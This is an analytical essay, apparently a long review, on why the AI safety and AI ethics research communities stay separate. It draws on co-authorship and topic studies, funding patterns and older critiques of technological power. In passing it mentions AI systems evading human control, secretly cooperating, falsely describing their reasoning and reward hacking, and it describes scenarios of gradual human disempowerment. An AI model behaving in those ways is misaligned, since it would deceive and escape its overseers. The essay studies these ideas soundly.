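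Erich Grunewald, whose 2023 study Häggström cites, looked for signs that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from present harms after the letters of that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Leading ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. Other evidence suggested some distraction. Three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit concerned subjects related to existential risk, and online searches about copyright seemed to fall slightly. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety camp, admitted that each piece of evidence was weak. None of it shows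 how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

According to Swoboda and colleagues, critics who make this argument have to show that talk of extinction caused developments such as the surge of investment in AI or the prominence of technology executives in policy debates, and that these developments then reduced attention to present harms. They thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the investment, and noted that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries. They judged the argument largely unsupported but allowed for some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might do little to prevent an existential catastrophe. One member of the group works for FLI, which published the pause letter, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

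Even proof that attention to extinction reduces attention to bias would not settle the quarrel. Moving some attention from bias to extinction may be justified if AI is fairly likely to kill everyone, but even a small diversion is a waste if the chance is negligible. Bristow and colleagues think two of the main causes of the conflict are disagreement about this probability and a difference in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethicists tend to put the worst-off first.

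### Attempts at reconciliation

Some researchers tried to connect the fields before the pause letter. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" in 2019, and Häggström credits them with stressing the continuities between the two. In December 2022 Scott Alexander, despite his criticisms of AI ethics, asked people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared "murderbots" to get on the same side. He pointed out that AI companies did not know how to control their systems, so neither group could get what it wanted.

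The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson proposed a more demanding kind of reconciliation in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They noted that companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They called the field's technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the "current and potential dangers" of advanced AI. On this view, future systems may be dangerous, and safety researchers should study institutions as part of their own work. On the EA Forum, however, one commenter called Lazar "intractably anti-EA", and another listed him among the critics competing for funding.

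An essay on the same forum, written soon after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, went further than Lazar and Nelson. It argued that both camps faced the same problem, the power of a few AI companies to decide for everybody else. Whether language models were mere parrots or close to superintelligence, the same companies would cause the harm and the same measures would restrain them. The author suggested competition law, lawsuits over copyright and human rights, and controls on computing power. The author also thought safety researchers should admit that ethicists had largely been right about the source of the danger.

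One commenter objected that the size of the danger still matters, because if AI is not going to become superintelligent, its benefits may well outweigh its harms and there may be no reason to oppose the companies. Another warned that members of a broad coalition would start to hide opinions their allies found strange. Still, the essay clearly shows that people in these circles could discuss corporate power.

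Narrower proposals avoid some of these difficulties. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in TIME for independent audits of AI labs. Such audits had already uncovered bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a system evading human control. Häggström wanted the two fields to unite against accelerationists, who fear regulation more than AI. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), the book chapter version of his essay, attributes the perceived conflict mostly to misunderstandings in its abstract. That seems too hopeful, since people can understand each other and still disagree about the probability of extinction.

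### Distrusting researchers and rejecting their subject

A safety researcher can think that Gebru argues unfairly and still study the concentration of power. Häggström comes close to doing so. He accuses Gebru and Torres of malicious quotation, but he still recommends Critch's production web, a story of structural failure in which automated companies slowly use up what humans need. He suggests it to readers who cannot take the paperclip example seriously. Hostility between the camps is therefore weak evidence for the discouragement claim unless it also led people to reject the topics ethicists studied.

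The Scoping Argument is the clearest case of rejecting a subject. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to ignore research on institutions and ownership, whoever wrote it, because engineers cannot build a remedy for the problems it describes. Roytburg and Miller suggest that this argument and the distraction argument explain the shortage of joint papers, but they did not test how many safety researchers believe either one. The LessWrong reply about "polarized territory" is also a rejection of a subject, in this case bias, but someone can avoid discussing bias and still be interested in markets and the state.

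A mistaken idea of what AI ethics covers may have mattered more than either. The LessWrong member who complained about the neglect of AI ethics used the term to mean mostly bias and discrimination, and Bristow and colleagues note that people often take the field for a list of faults in AI models. Someone with that impression would not have looked there for analysis of labour or corporate power, and could have missed it without being hostile to the people who wrote it.

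## How separate the two fields are in authors, topics and money

Angry remarks on forums and in newspapers show that some people in AI safety and AI ethics thought little of each other. Two recent studies used published papers to measure how far apart the two groups worked. *Mind the Gap!*, by Roytburg and Miller, examined who writes papers with whom. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), compared what the papers are about.

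### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences are general venues for AI or language processing, and the other three, including FAccT and AIES, specialise in ethics or trustworthy AI. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "racial bias". They then used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was neither field, which left 6,442. In the published version of the paper, the yearly number of safety and ethics papers rises from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

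Roytburg and Miller classed papers that matched only safety terms as safety, papers that matched only ethics terms as ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, based on each author's papers, and studied the 4,564 who had written at least two. Of these, 1,233 were purely safety, 1,003 were purely ethics, and 2,328, or 51 per cent, were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations are between two safety authors or two ethics authors. Each pair of authors who have written a paper together counts as one collaboration. Among safety authors, 73.5 per cent of collaborations are with other safety authors, and among ethics authors, 68.2 per cent are with other ethics authors. The three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if collaborations with mixed authors are left out.

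If the 2,236 pure authors chose their partners at random, about half of all lines would still fall within a group. Safety authors make up 55.1 per cent of these authors, so the chance that a line joins two safety authors is 0.551 × 0.551, or about 30 per cent. The chance that it joins two ethics authors is about 20 per cent.

| Collaboration between | If authors paired at random | Implied by the reported shares |
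|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 30.4% | 46.9% |
| Two ethics authors | 20.1% | 36.2% |
| One of each | 49.5% | 16.9% |

Safety and ethics authors thus write together about a third as often as they would if paired at random. The separation is clear, but 83.1 per cent makes it look more extreme to readers who assume that the figure for two perfectly mixed fields would be near zero.

The table has no row for mixed authors, who are the majority of repeat authors. If all 4,564 repeat authors had paired at random, about 76 per cent of the lines would have involved at least one mixed author. The real proportion may be quite different, but the 83.1 per cent leaves these authors out. But "mixed" can mean very little. Someone with nine papers on reward hacking and one that mentions "transparency", an ethics term, counts as mixed. Among all 20,690 authors, most of whom wrote only one paper, 18.3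 per cent were mixed. The share is higher for repeat authors partly because each additional paper is another chance to match a term from the other list.

The method also creates some of the separation it measures, because it labels authors by their papers, and writing a paper together pushes two people towards the same label. If the labels were strict, a purely safety author could never write with a purely ethics author, because their joint paper would have to match only safety terms and also only ethics terms. Roytburg and Miller found some collaborations between the groups, so they probably used looser labels when counting them. They tested the result against networks with shuffled labels and found that chance was very unlikely to explain it. But shuffling also removes the effect of shared papers, as does the random pairing in the table, so both comparisons make the fields look somewhat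 more separate than they are.

The word lists are a bigger problem for the discouragement claim. "Power dynamics", "economic displacement", "labor rights" and "AI governance" are all ethics terms, while "AI arms race", "multipolar dynamics" and "race to the bottom" are safety terms. A safety researcher who began to write about lost jobs would be counted as a mixed author and no longer as a safety author. This division matches the community's economic writing, which had much more about competition than about labour or ownership. But Roytburg and Miller took the division from surveys of the two fields and built it into their method, so their results can't confirm it.

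Their safety group is also much wider than the community around LessWrong. Their safety terms include "jailbreaking", "testing" and "validation", and the language model's instructions used a new way to make language models produce less harmful content as an example of safety research. Many people who do this work have presumably never read a post by Yudkowsky.

### The authors who connect the fields

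The abstract of *Mind the Gap!* also reports that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. The detailed results are about authors rather than papers. A safety author who has never worked with an ethics author may have a co-author who has, so a chain of co-authors can connect the two. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains between safety authors and ethics authors, and 88.1 per cent of these chains passed through the 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors, about 230 people. They concluded that the exchange between the fields depends on a few individuals and could easily break down.

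Most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller kept the same network but assigned the labels at random, 86.4 per cent of the chains between the two random groups still passed through the top 5 per cent, because a few very prolific people connect almost everyone in the network. There is better evidence that these people also work across the two fields more than others do, since removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within a group from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent.

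They also measured the share of author pairs that a chain of at most five steps could connect. It was 16.9 per cent for pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5 per cent when field labels were assigned at random. For two safety authors it was 23.6 per cent, but for two ethics authors it was only 15.0 per cent, so ethics authors were, on average, harder to connect to one another than to safety authors. Some of the distance between the fields comes from how spread out ethics researchers are, as one would expect in a field that draws on so many disciplines.

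### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are all those published at the FAccT and AIES conferences since both began in 2018, except proposals for talks and workshops. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with 1,397 from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. The organisations include MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic, so this collection is closer to the rationalist community than Roytburg and Miller's. They also include Meta, Google Research and several university laboratories, so many of the papers are ordinary machine learning research.

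One of the two read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risk categories. Some categories belonged almost entirely to one field. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages workers, people's inability to contest automated decisions, the collection of data without consent, and unequal effects on the climate. Almost no one but safety researchers studied AI systems that improve themselves, secretly cooperate with one another, or give a false account of their own reasoning.

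Ethics researchers often involved the people a system affects, for example in its design, but safety researchers hardly ever did. Ethics researchers also studied AI's present effects on working conditions in much more detail, while safety researchers were more interested in what the world would look like after artificial general intelligence.

The two fields' topics also overlapped a good deal. Both studied AI systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance, although often for different reasons. For instance, ethics researchers wanted governance to establish who is liable for harm, while safety researchers more often wanted it to make systems technically reliable.

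Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also tested whether the fields were converging. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the two fields' lists were in each year. The similarity rose over time, mainly because safety papers came to resemble the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who write with AI tools may just have begun to sound alike. Both fields have also begun studying large language models, which would make their vocabularies more similar even if their concerns had not changed.

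The category closest to structural failure is "accumulative systemic risks", and *Gradual Disempowerment* is one of its examples. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned the category to 114 safety papers, about 6 per cent of the total, which makes it joint thirteenth of 56. That is more papers than reward hacking has (97) and almost as many as instrumental goals (120). An instrumental goal is one, such as acquiring resources, that an AI system might pursue because it helps with almost any other goal. By mid-2025, then, safety researchers were studying slow, systemic dangers. The category is listed under "lack of monitoring", a heading for risks that arise because people don't understand how AI systems work, although the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on that.

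The dates of these papers are less clear. All four examples that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite are from 2024 or 2025. They say they chose the examples at random, and if half the papers in the category were older, four random picks would all be this recent only one time in sixteen. But Kasirzadeh wrote or co-wrote three of the four, so they may not be typical of the other 110. A count by year from the published annotations would be much better evidence. If most of the papers are recent, the work came late, as the discouragement claim predicts, but several rival explanations predict this too.

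Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 843 of the ethics papers, nearly half, under bias in automated decisions. Another 75 dealt with corporate capture of governance and regulation, 22 with the management and surveillance of workers by algorithm, and 15 with job losses and unequal wages. A safety researcher who regularly read papers from the two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, would therefore have met some political economy but much more about bias, which helps explain the common impression that AI ethics is mostly about bias. Closer contact with these conferences might not have taught safety researchers much about wages, although the 75 papers on corporate capture would have been a useful start on political economy.

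Neither study includes forum posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blogs because blogs usually lack the information the comparison needs, and Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings. *What failure looks like* and Critch's story of the production web both appeared as posts, so both collections miss two of the community's best-known accounts of structural failure. Including posts could make safety work look more focused on structural failure, or less, since the forums also hold a huge amount of technical discussion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out the "sociotechnical AI safety" that Lazar and Nelson had called for, because they found it unclear what the term means in practice. Leaving out work designed to join the two fields makes them look further apart.

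### How the separation continues

Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 study suggests how a community can stay separate while its members move into companies, universities and government. It begins with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do something about the ethics of technology. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, and finds forums about the future of AI and how to do the most good. Their members persuade her to work on AI risk, so she takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers from the same forums. She never needs to read any work on AI ethics, though nobody has told her to avoid it.

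Each of the practices that Ahmed and colleagues describe can guide such a person's attention. Forums and career advisers suggest what to read and where to apply. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive affect which problems seem urgent, and a student who expects it within a few years has little reason to spend those years on sociology. Research papers provide questions for later papers, and prize competitions pay people to answer questions the community has already chosen. Ahmed and colleagues based their account on a close reading of the community and did not follow a group of students over time, so this mechanism is plausible but they have not measured it.

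In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about how outsiders enter AI safety. Ahmed said some simply wanted funding. The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange collapsed in 2022, sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching and do safety research. Ahmed said the professors saw this as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. She had also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. If these cases are common, one can't infer people's beliefs from where they work or who pays them.

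Publishing habits make AI safety research harder for outsiders to find. Transformer quotes three reasons that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, heard from safety researchers outside universities for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Machine learning researchers in general now post their papers online before review for similar reasons, but safety researchers sometimes publish only on LessWrong, where a sociologist of technology is unlikely to look.

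Hiring works in a similar way. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Many small teams in other fields would say the same, but colleagues in AI safety often share houses and friends as well as offices, so the people they already know have probably read the same things.

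### Who pays for AI safety

American government agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organisations outside companies and universities turned to private donors, very often ones with strong ties to effective altruism. Transformer contrasts this with global health, where the movement supplies only a small part of the money. Coefficient Giving is the most prominent of these donors. The same small circle of donors also funds the programmes that train newcomers, such as MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. These donors therefore influence who enters the field as well as what they work on afterwards.

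The organisations are closely connected too. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and it has hired from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith. Even so, applicants whose ideas do not appeal to a handful of grantmakers have few other sources of funding.

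It is harder to show that donors' preferences determined what people studied. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a neural network do) partly to the views of grantmakers close to Anthropic. The figures in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post that compares funding with research, fit this explanation poorly. Interpretability had received only about $1 million in grants but got about 37 times the scientific attention that sum would predict. The post also found that funding for governance ran ahead of publications. Funders were apparently willing to pay for work on institutions before many people were available to do it, although governance research can easily leave out wages and ownership.

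According to the same post, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere turned "a one-donor field" into an international one. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety startups. Concentrated funding therefore explains what people studied before 2023 better than it explains what they study now. The discouragement claim is mostly about those earlier years, when anyone who wanted to study the political economy of AI as a safety problem had very few donors to ask.

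### Whether mistrust caused the separation

Neither study of papers can show that mistrust between their members keeps the fields separate. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but they measured co-authorship rather than the barriers themselves. Counts of joint papers also miss how much people may learn from reading researchers they would never write with. Citations would be better evidence of reading, but Roytburg and Miller chose not to use them because people cite papers for many different reasons.

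Comparisons with other pairs of fields would help show how much mistrust matters. Robotics researchers and computational linguists presumably write few papers together because they have different training and work on different problems, not because of any quarrel. If such pairs turned out to be as separate as safety and ethics, mistrust would add little to the explanation. It would also help to compare joint work before and after the disputes of 2023, but Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of papers, so their totals cannot show whether it became rarer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did compare years, and found that the two fields' topics grew more alike while the public quarrel got worse. That result is open to doubt, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if hostility had been driving the topics apart.

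Safety researchers were also cut off from fields that had no political quarrel with them. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what one feels towards somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the main academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Such rediscovery would be strong evidence for the discouragement claim if it had happened with work on labour or the state. But it happened with technical work, which nobody avoided for being political, so insularity alone can apparently cause it.

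Analysis of power also met resistance outside the rationalist community. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue in which Ahmed and colleagues published their study, told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power in AI because such papers were having trouble getting published. Metcalf said that many earlier reviews of the papers had amounted to "don't name power", or had called them too negative or too sweeping about a community. He had met this pressure even in interdisciplinary computing venues. Editors who champion rejected papers are not neutral, and some reviewers may have been right that the claims were too sweeping. But if Metcalf's account is accurate, reviewers could have discouraged computer scientists who had no contact with the rationalist community from writing about who controls AI.

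## What critics of technology had already written about power, institutions and markets

Critics of technology had been writing about power, institutions and markets for decades before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025. The paper argues that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI makes them unnecessary. How much AI safety researchers lost by not reading these critics depends on how closely the older arguments resemble this one.

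### Political economy

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner used "politics" to mean any arrangement of power and authority among people. He argued that machines can establish such arrangements much as laws do. His most useful example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers began developing in the late 1940s. It cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

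Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner blamed a long-standing pattern in which publicly funded agricultural research favoured big farms, so that some people "were bound to receive a better hand than others". Zwetsloot and Dafoe described nearly the same kind of structural failure 39 years later, but Winner also identified who gained.

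Langdon Winner describes a Chicago factory where, in the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost than his skilled workers did. McCormick gave the machines up after three years, but by then he had used them to destroy the moulders' union, which was why he had bought them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to adopt AI mainly because it will be better or cheaper than people. McCormick's example suggests that workers could lose their leverage before AI is either, if employers will accept a worse machine to get rid of workers who organise. Kulveit and colleagues do describe a similar motive for governments, since AI officials would not form independent power bases or defy orders on principle.

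Winner's best-known example is much weaker. He repeated a story that the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over his parkways to keep buses, and therefore poor and Black people, away from a public beach. Neff (2025) points out in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* that historians now largely discount that explanation, although the bridges were low. The harvester case doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

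Meredith Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) examined power within AI research itself. Whittaker had worked at Google and later led the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She argued that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control. Universities that want to study AI therefore depend on those companies, which can then influence what anyone knows about AI and about their own business. She compared this to the Cold War, when the American military shaped what academics studied and punished dissenters.

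In December 2020, for example, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on large language models, a technology central to Google's business. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Whittaker probably gave too little credit to new ideas, such as the neural network design behind modern language models. But her point about dependence has held up even for AI companies. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI and Anthropic needed partnerships with Microsoft and Amazon to get enough computing power.

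People close to AI safety eventually took up the same subject. Researchers from Epoch and the Centre for the Governance of AI were among those who wrote *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing power, and warned that academics might scrutinise the largest models less as a result.

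The economist Daron Acemoglu made the most detailed case about labour in *Harms of AI* (2021), arguing that companies automate too much because what saves a firm money can still make society poorer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker costs a firm $20 an hour, a machine does the same job for $19, and the worker's next best job would produce $12 of value. Buying the machine saves the firm $1, but society loses $7 because it spends $19 to free labour worth $12.

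Acemoglu also argued that automation could harm democracy, because workers' political power depends partly on employers needing them. This is very close to the central mechanism of *Gradual Disempowerment*, published four years later. He has since argued that "shared prosperity" was the main promise that held liberal democracy together, until the move to a postindustrial economy broke it (summarised in Fortune, 2026).

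Acemoglu differs from Kulveit and colleagues over whether companies and governments can redirect the technology. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could extend workers' judgement and create new tasks for them. They attribute the present emphasis on automation to poor incentives, early choices that are hard to reverse and an ideology that favours replacing people. Their nine policy proposals include tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. Such measures work best while people can still do work that machines can't do more cheaply.

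### Institutional erosion

Computer scientists who study fairness often try to build a model that treats groups equally by some mathematical standard. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) described five "traps" in this approach. One is to consider only the model. A program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend may produce fair scores, but a judge may follow them for some defendants and ignore them for others. Another is to overlook how the program changes the institution that adopts it, for example by making judges value what it can measure.

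Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system would not be enough. Selbst and colleagues had made the same general argument about fairness in 2019, at the conference now called FAccT. However, they were writing about courts and employers that still had people in charge, and did not discuss what would happen if people no longer were.

Virginia Eubanks came closer to that question in *Automating Inequality* (2018). In 2006 Indiana hired IBM to automate and privatise decisions about who qualified for welfare. Call centres replaced caseworkers who had known their clients, and people with a missing document could lose their benefits for "failure to cooperate". The caseworkers' discretion had protected people from mistakes in the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly treats officials' discretion as one of the things that keep a state responsive to its citizens. But other safeguards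 still worked in Indiana, and the state cancelled the contract in 2009 after complaints from clients, lawyers and legislators.

Neff generalises from such cases, arguing that companies and governments promote AI for its efficiency and neglect accountability, so people often have no easy way to challenge a harmful decision. British police, for instance, have scanned crowds on London streets with facial recognition. The Biden White House set out principles for a right to opt out of automated systems, but they were not binding. Neff also reports that two American companies control 55 per cent of the world's cloud computing capacity. She argues that even ordinary software can weaken accountability when institutions put speed and growth first. Kulveit and colleagues add that more capable systems could also weaken accountability because officials may be unable to follow how the AI reached its decisions,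 and may need another AI to review them.

Acemoglu warned in 2021 that online platforms were damaging the political discourse democracy needs, and that better surveillance would make dissent harder. Kulveit and colleagues share both concerns and add a third, about ideologies that no longer need human believers.

### Market-driven failure

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) explains how companies such as Google and Facebook make money from data about people's behaviour. They collect more data than they need to run their services, use it to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers, who are their paying customers. Predictions are worth more when they come true, so the companies also gain by steering people towards the predicted behaviour.

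Zuboff argued that older industrial firms needed the public as both workers and customers, which gave people some power over them. She noted that General Motors employed more people in the depths of the Great Depression than Google or Facebook did at their highest market values. She considered companies that no longer depend on the public in these ways a threat to democracy. The newer firms still needed people as a source of data, though, and advertisers still needed them as buyers.

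The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a simpler comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News. He likened technology companies that pursue growth regardless of the consequences to an AI Elon Musk had imagined, which was told to pick strawberries and covered the whole world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought the companies' founders found this scenario plausible because they assumed a superintelligence would act as their own companies do. "You never see these companies picking ethics over revenue," Whittaker said of the underlying complaint, in a remark that the AI Now Institute republished.

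Chiang used the comparison to argue for worrying about capitalism and worrying less about superintelligence, but it can also support the opposite view. If companies do harm even though they need staff who can refuse, resign or talk to journalists, a company without human staff could do more harm. Dominic Leggett connected the two fears in *Feeding the Beast* (2021), presented at AIES. As Kulveit and colleagues report, he described corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose" and noted that weak laws can leave them legally obliged to harm people if shareholders benefit.

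### The older arguments beside the six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, nearly all of which earlier writers had made in some form. For example, in a 2018 work that Kulveit and colleagues cite repeatedly, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz suggested that AI might replace workers across most tasks instead of moving them to new ones.

| Claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* | Closest earlier arguments | What is new or in dispute |
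|---|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically | Winner on technology that favours the already powerful | Critics would dispute "fairly well" |
| They do so partly because they need human labour and thought | Political scientists on taxes and armies; Zuboff and Acemoglu on firms | The paper treats culture in the same way |
| People lose influence as these systems need them less | Zuboff and Acemoglu again; Korinek and Stiglitz on workers | The need could disappear in all three systems |
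| AI will pursue existing bad incentives more effectively | Zuboff, Chiang and Leggett | AI could also replace the staff who might object |
| Failure in one system makes the others worse | Whittaker on firms and research; Acemoglu on firms and politics | All three could fail together, leaving none to correct the rest |
| People could lose power permanently, and perhaps die out | Leggett; safety writers such as Bostrom and Critch | Most critics of technology ignored or rejected this |

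The largest addition Kulveit and colleagues make to this earlier criticism is the idea that humans could stop being useful altogether. The tomato harvester put farmworkers out of work, but other employers still needed labour, the state still taxed it, and the growers still sold to people. They describe a situation in which none of these three conditions holds. They credit Korinek and Stiglitz with the economic part of the idea, and say their own contribution is to generalise earlier work that studied each system separately.

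Correlated failure is the other important addition. Indiana's welfare system recovered because people outside it could still make the governor listen. If the same technology had weakened the press, the courts and the voters' economic position at the same time, perhaps nobody could have forced a correction. Earlier critics had studied some connections between two systems, such as corporate money in politics or in universities. Kulveit and colleagues added an explanation of how a remedy can spread the problem, as when a state starts supporting people who have lost their wages. They argue from historical analogies and incentives, so their explanation is less certain than the documented cases in the older work.

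The most serious disagreement is over the word "humans". Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as how far a system satisfies what people want, "individually or collectively", and set aside whether the system is just. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, explains that critics find this kind of language unsatisfactory because talk of existential safety treats humanity as a single subject. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman has objected that writing about AI has long done this. A system can serve the average person better while it serves migrants or welfare claimants worse. In the critics' view, many people were disempowered before language models existed, and an account that starts from "fairly aligned" institutions leaves them out.

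The two sides also disagree about who will end up with power. Whittaker and Acemoglu fear that a small group of companies will control everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen, but argue that the companies' owners may lose control too. Breaking up the largest firms would help with the danger Whittaker describes, but it might worsen the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe if more competitors meant more pressure to hand decisions to AI.

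Some of the older work also rejected premises that Kulveit and colleagues rely on. Acemoglu held that the harms come from how companies currently develop AI and are not inherent in the technology. Winner warned about arguments from "practical necessity", in which someone answers any appeal to justice with "that's no way to run a railroad". He thought nothing about technology is necessary in an absolute sense, though it becomes harder to refuse once people have built their lives around it. The claim that firms will have to give up human oversight to stay competitive is an argument of this kind. It may well be true, but Winner would ask who benefits when everyone believes it.

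### What the paper cites

The reference list of *Gradual Disempowerment* has 70 entries. Sorted by main subject, they divide as follows.

| Field | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and existential risk | 24 | 34% |
| Political science and public administration | 14 | 20% |
| Economics and business | 10 | 14% |
| Cultural evolution and psychology | 9 | 13% |
| Science and technology studies, media studies and sociology | 6 | 9% |
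| AI ethics and technology law | 5 | 7% |
| Press and social media | 2 | 3% |

Some entries could go in more than one row. Leggett's paper, for example, is about existential risk but appeared at an ethics conference. Moving a few such works would change the smaller categories but not the general picture. Political science and economics together have as many entries as AI safety, although three of the ten economics entries are there for national statistics. Winner, Whittaker, Acemoglu, Selbst, Zuboff and Chiang are missing.

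The paper draws on much scholarship about power, but little of it comes from people who study power in the AI industry. Its main political sources are about states, and several are decades old, such as Charles Tilly's 1990 history of how European rulers' need for soldiers and taxes made them more responsive to their subjects. One of the six entries in the row on technology studies and sociology is a 2015 article on technological determinism by Allan Dafoe, who later helped introduce the idea of structural risk. It appeared in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a leading journal of the field, so at least one person close to AI safety knew that literature well.

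Zuboff and Acemoglu had both argued that people lose political influence when companies stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues did not cite these earlier versions of their main argument. Scholars normally cite such work if they know about it, so they probably either did not know it or did not see the connection. A missing citation doesn't prove that nobody had read the work, however, and people also pick up ideas in conversation.

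### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

A year before *Gradual Disempowerment*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) had already combined the two literatures in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasted a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller AI harms build up and weaken society until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. She cited Bostrom and other writers on existential risk as well as Gebru, Zuboff and Acemoglu, and she has published at both FAccT and AIES.

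She used systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance in one part of a network spreads to others and sometimes grows. A trading error, for example, can set off automated responses across a whole financial market. She applied the method to an imagined 2040 in which AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. In this scenario, companies have resisted the taxes needed to fund a basic income, fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers.

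Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Any one of these problems might have been manageable alone. The story includes conflict over money, which Critch's production web leaves out.

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its potential for good. She replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, and pointed to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. She also considered the objection that such a process is too complex to predict, and answered that complexity is a reason to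 monitor how harms interact. She proposed a network of bodies watching different sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, together with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

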